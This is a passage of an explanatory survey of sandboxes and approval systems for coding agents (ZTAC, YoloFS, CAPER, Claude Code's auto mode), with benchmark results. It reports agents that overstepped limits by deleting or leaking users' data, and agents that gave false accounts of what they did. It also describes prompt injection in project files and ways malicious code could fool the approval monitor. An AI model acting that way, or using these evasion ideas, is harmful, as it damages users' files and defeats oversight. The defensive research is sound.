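| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| The same list with a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 |
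| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

In the two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent was allowed both to read the data and to contact the server it sent the data to. Unlike the labels in HiStar and Flume, ZTAC doesn't track data between a read and a later request.

The 14 requests held for review count as contained because nobody approved them. If a tired developer had approved them all, as many as 16 attacks could have succeeded. That would still be far fewer than 56, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the command sandbox in the test imitates those of deployed agents but leaves out the prompts those agents show. When Commey removed the approval step from ZTAC, 18 more attacks succeeded, so prompts might have helped the other configurations too.

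ZTAC completed 43 of the 46 ordinary operations, while the allowlist with a command sandbox completed all 46 and all seven workflows. The delays ZTAC adds are small for an agent that makes a few requests a minute. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request. Programs take 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC.

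These results are weak evidence of how ZTAC would perform against an attacker who had studied it, because Commey scripted the attacks. Commey also didn't test a complete coding agent, which would need new tools that send every request to the broker. While building the suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which involved confusing a name with an object. Commey fixed all eight, but others probably remain, since this mistake appeared seven times even in a system designed to prevent it.

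### Files that other tools run later

ZTAC's default policy has 26 path rules. One group of them covers files that other programs may later run or follow outside the sandbox, including shell scripts, automated build instructions and the settings of editors and coding agents. The agent needs approval to write these files, and the programs it starts can't write them at all. Only git may write to the project's ".git" directory.

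Some tools recognise a special directory by the files in it, regardless of its name. ZTAC's rules therefore specify the identifying file, such as the one that defines a virtual environment.

Deployed agents have similar rules. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the protected paths in Claude Code, which include git data, editor settings, shell start-up files and the settings of several package managers. An allow rule in the settings doesn't approve writes to these paths in advance. In auto mode, a second model reviews them, but the mode that bypasses permissions allows them. OpenAI keeps ".git" and two directories of agent settings read-only in Codex's default sandbox. If ".git" is only a pointer to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory as well, so its protection too covers the object that the name refers to.

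All these lists depend on someone knowing which files other tools run. In the web shop, Claude Code's list covers npm's settings file but not the package file, which defines what "npm test" does. Protecting the package file would add a prompt whenever the agent added a library or changed a script. Tests are even harder to protect, because writing them is part of the agent's job and the developer will run them later without a sandbox. Commey accepts that no path rule can deal with an edited test or build file, and that somebody has to review the change itself.

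## YoloFS: holding a command's file changes for review

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that lets a developer review an agent's changes before they become permanent. A command and its descendants can change files without prompting the developer, but the original files stay intact until the developer accepts the changes. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS after studying public reports of coding agents misusing files. They describe it in the same paper that compares the sandboxes of six harnesses.

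### 290 public reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. They consist of 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 posts on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

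Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand to develop definitions for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which provided a check on the first 100 and initial labels for the rest. The researchers reviewed the agent's labels by hand and refined the definitions.

The impact figures cover only the incidents and demonstrated attacks. The number of reports with a known answer comes from an earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues.

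| | Known in | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent did | 207 | overwrote data 44%, deleted it 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm was | 205 | inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| How the agent reacted | 152 | carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | 201 | immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Recovery | 180 | easy 31%, with effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

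The 42% includes harm to system files, to the user's other files and to stored secrets.

In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effects. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80, the user had turned prompts off or routinely approved everything. These groups overlap because a report can have several causes.

One incident began much like the web shop example. A user chose "allow always" during an npm installation, and Google's Gemini CLI then deleted the user's documents, downloads and desktop files.

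These reports are evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show how often agents cause harm. Nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from, and people rarely post about sessions that went well. Claude Code has the most reports, with 97, but this may be because it has more users or because they file public issues more readily. The share of users who noticed the harm immediately is probably too high, since a user who never notices a leak won't report it.

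### Staging changes

YoloFS covers the computer's whole existing filesystem. A hook in the harness runs each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as its root directory, and the command's child processes inherit that root. The kernel also recognises the agent's processes by this root and prevents them from committing changes or altering access rules.

Three structures hold the changes:

- A **file store** keeps the contents of every new or changed file.
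- An **override tree** records where the agent's processes should find each changed path. A path can lead to a staged file, to a file in the original filesystem or to nothing.
- A **journal** lists each change to the override tree in order.

Suppose a build script in the web shop makes three changes:

| The script's action | Override tree afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrites cart.js | cart.js leads to staged file 1 |
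| Renames catalogue.db to old.db | old.db leads to the original catalogue.db, and catalogue.db leads to nothing |
| Deletes README.md | README.md leads to nothing |

The agent's processes now see the changed project, while all three original files are still in place. YoloFS renames the database without copying it, whereas OverlayFS, a standard Linux filesystem for layering changes over existing files, would copy the whole file.

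Staging also deals with the backup script from the labelling example. If the test runner writes backup.sh inside YoloFS, the nightly job can't run it, because the scheduler works with the original filesystem, where the file doesn't appear unless the developer commits the changes.

The developer's editor also shows the old files until then. If the developer edits a file the agent has changed, a later commit could overwrite that edit, because YoloFS leaves conflicts to other tools. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes another system that stages agents' edits so that the edits need no prompts, but that system merges them with the original files.

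### Snapshots and travel

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. The entries between two consecutive markers record one command's changes, and the agent gets a summary of those changes. If a later command changes a file that is already staged, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old version.

The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, an operation Zhong and colleagues call travel. YoloFS replays the journal up to that point and rebuilds the override tree. It keeps the abandoned changes so the developer can see what went wrong. If the agent runs commands 1, 2 and 3, returns to the snapshot after command 1 and then runs command 4, the project contains the changes from 1 and 4, and the developer can still inspect those from 2 and 3.

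The snapshots divide the journal by time, not by process. If a worker from "npm test" keeps running, its later changes would appear under the next command. Returning to a snapshot restores the files but wouldn't by itself stop the worker, which could damage them again.

### Rules that change during a session

Staging can't undo a read, so YoloFS checks access before it happens. Each rule gives a path one of five policies:

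| Policy | Reading | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| allow | allowed | allowed, but staged |
| write-ask | allowed | asks the developer |
| read-only | allowed | refused |
| ask | asks the developer | asks the developer |
| deny | refused | refused |

A path without its own rule uses the rule of the nearest directory above it that has one. When a process needs permission, the kernel pauses it and shows the developer the path, the operation and the process name. If the developer doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

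The developer can answer once or save the answer as a rule. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the policy develops as the agent works. The developer can also relax a rule during a session, which Landlock doesn't allow for a running process.

A saved rule applies to a path regardless of which program uses it. This avoids the weakness of text filters, but it also prevents a rule from distinguishing between descendant processes. Suppose npm needs a home-directory settings file that contains a registry token. If the developer allows access permanently, every install hook can read the token too. Allowing access once would be safer because the prompt names the process, but the prompt would appear again at the next installation.

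YoloFS's *Design and implementation* suggests saving a rule for a whole directory so that the next hundred accesses don't cause prompts. Such a rule is convenient for a directory of fonts but risky for one that also holds credentials.

### A build from start to commit

Zhong and colleagues give the example of "cargo build", a command that builds a program written in Rust. Like npm, it can run scripts supplied by the project's dependencies. Here one dependency is malicious, and its script tries to read the developer's login key. Suppose the script also overwrites a source file:

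1. The agent runs "cargo build" through YoloFS. The developer doesn't have to approve the command.
2. Cargo starts the compiler, which writes its output to the project directory. The rules allow this, and YoloFS stages the new files.
3. Cargo starts the dependency's script, which overwrites the source file. YoloFS stages this change as well, and the original file stays intact.
4. The script tries to read the login key. The home directory has the "ask" policy, so the kernel pauses the script. The developer refuses and saves a rule that denies access to the key.
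5. The build ends and YoloFS takes a snapshot. The agent sees a summary with the refused read and the changed source file.
6. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different dependency. This build causes no damage.
7. At the end of the session, the developer sees the remaining changes together with the refused read and the new rule. The developer can commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged.
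8. The developer commits, and YoloFS applies the changes to the original filesystem.

The developer answers one question during the build, and it concerns a specific file rather than the whole command.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents notice such damage, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command also destroys something. A code formatter deletes documentation, for instance, and a packaging command deletes the source code. In three projects, the agent could read the damaging script directly. In five, the script was called through a Makefile or a chain of other scripts, and in the other three, the damaging code was a compiled program without source code.

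The YoloFS evaluation used Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and three other harnesses. The agent had no instruction to look for damage.

| | Undid the damage | Left it staged | Asked the user | Damaged the files | Did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
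| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex asked each time to run the command outside its sandbox. Its prompt showed the command but not the hidden damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, the agent did well when the damage didn't fit the task. When a compiled code-style checker deleted two files, the agent found this unusual and restored them. It did worse when the damage looked plausible. One deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original directory, which the agent noticed but considered a normal part of deployment. It also accepted two commands that reset configuration files.

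YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 cases as damage caught. That is generous, because in three of them the agent had accepted the damage, and the experiment didn't test whether a developer would have rejected it. Staging did keep the original files unchanged in all 11 cases.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. A missing file would be less obvious among the thousands that a real build writes. *Shall We Approve?* also reports a later, larger test without the developer's review or permission prompts, in which an agent with YoloFS's change summaries undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs.

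### Fewer questions on routine tasks

A second experiment used 112 tasks, each a single operation, such as copying a file or searching a directory. Some paths were inside the project, some outside it, and some led through symbolic links. A program answered the prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could.

| | Successful tasks | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
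| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Most of YoloFS's advantage over plain Claude Code came from work inside the project, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to none. Outside the project, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex needed no more prompts than YoloFS, but it often ran a command twice, first inside its sandbox and then outside.

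The count includes only prompts that block the agent, so it leaves out the final review. A fair comparison of the developer's effort would add the time spent reading the changes. The tasks also provide little evidence about builds, which may read caches and settings throughout the home directory. And because the program approved everything, the experiment doesn't show whether people would refuse the right requests.

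### Speed

When reading and writing a large staged file, YoloFS stayed within 2% of ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath it, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. YoloFS also didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated, because the kernel keeps only the current override tree and leaves the history in the journal. OverlayFS couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots.

Zhong and colleagues also timed a more realistic job, which built the Linux kernel and then rebuilt it after each of a series of patches. YoloFS took 3.5 seconds longer than ext4, all of them at the end, when it committed more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. A developer would hardly notice the delays from YoloFS, but it needs its own kernel module and supports only two versions of Linux.

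### Secrets and remote services

YoloFS limits the damage from a command's processes by making their file changes reversible, so it works only for effects that someone can still reverse at review time. It doesn't remove any processes from T, the set that the command starts, or restrict what they can do to files in directories where the rules allow writing.

It therefore doesn't help once a process has read a secret and sent it away. Zhong and colleagues accept this and rely on the access rules to protect secrets. In the web shop, an "ask" or "deny" rule would protect the login key but not the registry token, which isn't in a file. Passwords in the project directory also need a stricter rule than the rest of the project, but the tests may need to read them.

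Restoring a snapshot also won't reverse changes to remote services, such as when an install hook publishes a package or a test deletes records from an online database. *Agent Mesh* (2026) reports this problem on another platform that stages file changes, where package installations, database writes by individual services, hooks that ran after a write and calls to model providers all had effects outside the staging area.

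Restoring files can cause new problems. Suppose a test creates an account on a remote server and saves the account number in a file. If the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, the file disappears but the account remains, and running the test again creates a second account. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which studies restored agents, describes the same risk with credentials and found no general way to tie such outside effects to an agent's snapshots. However, YoloFS keeps the abandoned file, so the developer could find the number and remove the first account.

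Zhong and colleagues treat remote services as a separate problem but suggest the same principles: show the effects, make them reversible where possible, and ask before causing any that can't be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by queuing messages and other outgoing actions until the whole task has been checked. In the paper's tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect became final, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14.

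A queue works for messages that can wait, but "npm install" can't continue until the registry responds. Cordon also works on the agent's tool calls, and a request from an install hook isn't a separate tool call. For builds, a developer would still need network limits like those in Claude Code's sandbox.

### Changes that nobody reads

With staging, the developer reviews changes once at the end instead of approving many commands before they run. Zhong and colleagues argue that the developer makes fewer and better-informed decisions this way, because they see the actual changes and the agent has already undone its obvious mistakes. YoloFS shows only the net result, so a temporary file that a build creates and deletes doesn't appear.

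Reviewing changes before committing them works well when a command changes three source files, but poorly for a long build, since nobody will read through 100,000 changed files. One of the 290 reports describes a user who repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. Users could easily approve a longer list at the end of a session without reading it either, and Zhong and colleagues haven't tested the review with people.

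Some changes are also hard to judge from the list. A compiled library from "npm install" looks normal even if a malicious hook has added harmful code to it. As with a package manager's confined installation, the protection ends when the developer commits the library and runs the tests from an ordinary terminal.

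## CAPER: approving a command after seeing its effects

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a project's build output and recompile the project, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". In one project, the command deletes the build directory and then recreates it. In another, it deletes the source code and the git history. The request and the command are the same in both projects, but the Makefiles define "clean" differently.

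The example comes from *Shall We Approve?*, which presents an approval system called CAPER. CAPER runs each command in a container and records what the command and its descendants do. A separate model then decides whether to keep the results. YoloFS also shows a command's file changes after it has run, but it leaves the judgement to the agent and the developer.

### Why the command text isn't enough

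An approver that sees only the request and the command has to treat both projects alike. If it blocks the command with probability p, its chances of making a mistake in each project add up to one:

P(allows the harmful run) + P(blocks the harmless run) = (1 − p) + p = 1

A stricter approver has a higher p, so it stops more harmful runs, but the number of harmless runs it stops rises by the same amount. A more capable model doesn't help either, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two projects.

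An approver could read the Makefile first, but the Makefile may call a script that starts a compiled program. The approver then has to predict what all this code will do. The approver also needs to see the user's request, because the user might want the source directory deleted.

Many approvers still judge a command by its text. *CARE* (2026) presents a rule-based checker for agents' shell commands and compares it with two language-model judges. The judges' prompts contain the command and some general instructions but nothing about the project, so each judge would receive the same prompt for "make clean && make" in either project.

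### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode also decides before a command runs. The 93% approval figure mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Auto mode therefore gives most of these decisions to a second model, the classifier.

Claude Code first applies the developer's own rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reconsiders the action, this time reasoning before it decides.

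The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool outputs, where an attacker could have planted instructions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script, because writing it was a tool call. But it doesn't receive the contents of a Makefile that came with the project, even if the agent has read the file.

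Anthropic has since made Claude Code check for uncommitted work before a command such as "git reset --hard" and pass the result to the classifier. This helps with known destructive commands, but not with a Makefile that deletes files. A saved rule for exactly "npm test" still applies in auto mode, so that command skips the classifier.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real actions that went beyond what a user had wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

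| | Ordinary calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Showing the classifier the effects wouldn't fix such misses, because it had already identified what the command would do.

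Human approvers may do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

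The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the gap is large enough that human approval of every command looks like a poor safeguard. The danger in this test was visible in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how either approver would handle a harmless-looking command.

### How CAPER runs a command

Suppose the web shop's test script also deletes the product catalogue when it finishes. CAPER handles "npm test" in five steps:

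1. It takes a snapshot of the container that holds the project.
2. It runs the command in that container without network access. A tool named strace records system calls from npm and every process it starts. CAPER holds back the command's output so the agent can't react to it yet.
3. It compares the files before and after the run and reduces the record to a short effects report, which includes the deleted catalogue.
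4. It gives the approver the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. The approver, a language model separate from the agent, decides whether these effects fit the request.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the container as it is and releases the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command therefore runs only once. When a command is blocked, the agent can look for a safer way to do the same job, such as running the tests without the clean-up step.

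In the earlier notation, CAPER doesn't need to know everything that the processes in T could bring about. It records what they did in one run, E, and allows the command if

E ⊆ S

S is still what the user meant to allow, and the approver has to infer it from the request. But the approver can more easily judge whether the user wanted a particular file deleted than list in advance everything the user would accept.

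CAPER keeps or discards all of a command's effects together. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe ef, a tool that gives human users finer control. It runs a command, lists the file changes made by the command's whole process tree and asks the user whether to apply them. A developer who runs "ef npm test" can keep some of the changes and discard others. The researchers designed ef to guard against accidents, not against programs that actively try to get around it.

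### The effects report

A short command can produce tens of kilobytes of recorded system calls, mostly from loading libraries and looking up settings. CAPER keeps three kinds of effect: lasting file changes, attempts to use the network, and output that the agent would see. For small text files, it also shows which lines changed.

When a process produces output or tries to use the network, CAPER's report lists files the same process had already read. If a test runner reads a password file and then tries to contact a server, the approver sees both. If the test runner instead passes the password to a helper program, the report wouldn't link the helper's network attempt to the password file. It would still include the read, because CAPER always lists reads of credential files.

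One test command ran a project script that supposedly checked dependencies. The script read the project's ".env" password file and tried to connect to outside addresses. CAPER reduced 165 KB of recorded system calls to a 3.4 KB report, and the approver blocked the command because checking dependencies requires neither action.

CAPER would be less likely to detect use of the web shop's registry token, because the token is in an environment variable, which a process can read from its own memory without a system call. But CAPER checks output for text that looks like a credential, so it might detect a test that prints the token.

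The report can be at most 8 KB. If the effects don't fit, CAPER groups or counts the files that processes read, and then summarises the file changes. This is sensible for a model with limited attention, but a build that changes thousands of files could leave the approver with little more than totals, and a deleted source file might be easy to miss.

### Hidden harm and harmless twins

To test CAPER, its developers built on the YoloFS experiment in which ordinary commands secretly damage files. Zhong and colleagues report 11 such tasks, but CAPER's developers started from 13 because the YoloFS code repository contains two projects missing from the published results. One creates a backup and the other generates documentation.

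The new benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does what the user wants but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without source code.

Each dangerous task has a harmless version. The request, the command and the other files are the same, but the tool does only what it is supposed to do. An approver that blocks the command in the harmless version has made a mistake.

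The same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted the tasks with CAPER and six other systems. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are language models made to judge safety. CAPER's developers also ran it inside Claude Code, in place of auto mode's classifier.

| System | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely | Harmful command blocked | Harmless twin blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
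| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 18.6% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – | – |
| CAPER in Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 60.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

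The five approvers that judge text blocked harmful commands and harmless twins at almost the same rate, as the equation predicts. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only one of the 102 twins.

TS-Guard did worse than having no approval step. It blocked 39% of the commands in the test but few of the harmful ones. Perhaps it often stopped the agent from inspecting a tool before running it.

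The cleanest comparison is between the two approvers in Claude Code, because they used the same agent and approver model. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. However, the approver model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so the auto mode result doesn't measure the classifier that Anthropic's customers use.

The 1.0% figure understates how much harmless work CAPER blocked, because it counts only the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 52.5% of the 204 tasks, or about 107. Only 102 tasks were dangerous, so CAPER must have blocked a command in at least five of the harmless twins.

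### SABER: 682 varied tasks

The harm in YoloFS-Ext is always a deleted or overwritten file. To cover more kinds of harm, CAPER's developers used the benchmark from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which puts an agent in a realistic project and checks what it has done by the end. The harms include leaked credentials, destroyed databases and weakened security settings.

SABER covers three situations. In some tasks, a project file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. In others, nobody is attacking, but the agent can choose between a safe and a risky way to do the job. In the rest, the request sounds reasonable, but something in the project, such as a note that the database is in production, makes it dangerous.

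SABER has 716 tasks, and CAPER's developers used the 682 that need only a shell:

| System | Harm | Completed safely | Stopped safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 13.6% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
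| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% |
| CAPER in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% |

"Stopped safely" means that the agent refused or asked the user before doing any harm.

The choice of agent affected the harm rate more than any text-based approver did. Without an approver, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. The best text-based approver reduced GLM-5.3-Flash's rate only to 14.8%.

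These figures aren't comparable with the original SABER results, where even the best of 13 models caused harm in 54.7% of runs. Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the model failed to do the task. CAPER's developers also changed the scoring after finding errors in it. In one case, SABER had counted a search for the text "scp" as running the file-copying program of that name. Revising the test used to evaluate one's own system is a little awkward, but CAPER also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

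CAPER's advantage varied with the kind of harm. It reduced information leaks to 4.3%, compared with 18.5% for auto mode, and tampering with code to 2.6%, compared with 17.5%. For destroyed data, auto mode did slightly better, at 13.0% compared with 14.3%. Deletion is often obvious from a command's text, which may explain why seeing the effects helped less there.

The agent completed fewer SABER tasks with CAPER than without approval. CAPER blocked nearly a quarter of all commands and at least one command in 79% of the tasks. SABER has no matching harmless versions of its tasks, so these results don't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

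### Why YoloFS left more harm

YoloFS records the same file changes as CAPER, yet 35.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the agent undid the changes. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 tasks in which it did so, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

CAPER's developers conclude that the judgement must be made outside the agent and before the changes take effect. Making it outside the agent seems right, because an agent that has just chosen a command may be too ready to accept its results. But the experiment doesn't isolate that factor, since CAPER's approver was also a different model with different instructions.

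Timing is less clear, because YoloFS normally holds changes until the developer accepts them. CAPER recreated only the part of YoloFS that the agent uses and scored the files before any review, so a careful developer could have rejected the remaining damage.

On SABER, YoloFS left 1.5 percentage points more harm than running commands without approval, a difference small enough to be due to chance. CAPER attributes it to the fact that a credential can't be taken back once it has been sent. That is a real limit of undoing file changes, but the test didn't use YoloFS's access rules, which can prompt the developer before a process reads a secret.

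### Predicted and observed effects

Predicting a command's effects would be simpler than running the command before approving it. CAPER tested prediction by having a model read the command and the files it refers to, following references up to three levels deep. The approver then received the prediction instead of the effects report.

| What the approver saw besides the conversation | Harm | Completed safely | Twins blocked |
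| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without changed lines | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as much as observation did, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It blocked every twin with a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. It even blocked about half of the twins whose code was fully readable. CAPER's developers attribute this to uncertainty, since an approver that has only a prediction can't be sure the tool does nothing else.

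A developer would probably turn off an approver that blocked so much ordinary work. Predictions of indirect effects therefore seem to be a poor basis for automatic blocking, but they may help a person notice a danger if they are added to the approval prompt, as proposed earlier.

Showing the approver the changed lines mattered only when a tool overwrote a file. Without those lines, harm in these tasks rose from 3 cases to 10, because the approver saw only that a file's size had changed. In one task, a compiled deployment tool also replaced a source file with the comment "// removed". This was obvious from the changed lines, and after the command was blocked, the agent copied the files to the staging directory itself.

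A weaker approver model benefited less. Showing it each command's effects cut the share of harmless twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The evidence apparently led it to approve some harmful commands that it would otherwise have blocked.

Surprisingly, an approver that saw the effects and the command but not the user's request did better than CAPER did with the whole conversation. It allowed harm in only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. Evidently, the harm in these tasks could be recognized without knowing what the user had asked for.

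YoloFS-Ext is therefore a good test of whether an approver can detect hidden harm, but it makes judging what a user wants too easy. CAPER excluded some of the harder tasks, like the deployment script that the agent accepted in the original YoloFS experiment, because the damage fell on files that the request itself was about.

### Delay and cost

CAPER's sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds. A SABER task had about ten approvals, so the total delay was roughly 40 seconds. The approver took about as long without the effects report, so most of this delay comes from calling a model to approve commands.

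The models cost 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without evidence and 0.6 cents without approval. This seems affordable next to the cost of a lost database.

Long builds could be slower, because strace repeatedly stops each process to inspect its system calls. Recording added only 14 milliseconds to a typical command, but that command took less than a tenth of a second. None of the measurements covers a job comparable to the Linux kernel build described earlier. Strace also relies on ptrace, so a test that runs a debugger would probably fail, as it would under sudo's tracing method.

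### What a single run can miss

Like YoloFS, CAPER can't undo changes to remote services. Its developers therefore turned off the network, which also makes "npm install" fail unless the packages are already there.

CAPER suggests allowing approved addresses, such as the package registry, since it can roll back anything the project downloads. That works for downloads, but the web shop's install hook could use the registry token to publish a package at the same address. It would be safer to send requests to a proxy that records them and returns placeholder answers. The approver would then see the attempt to publish before anything left the machine, though an installation would still need the real packages.

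An attacker could also write code that appears safe while CAPER monitors it. A malicious library might check whether it is in a container, wait for a certain date or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. It could put text in a file or in its output to mislead the approver. CAPER instructs the approver not to obey such text and to look for changes that take effect later, but neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works.

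Code that acts later is the hardest of these to catch. As with YoloFS, a compiled library can look normal in the report on its installation. CAPER observes the library again when the agent runs "npm test", but harmful code that acts only outside a container would escape both checks.
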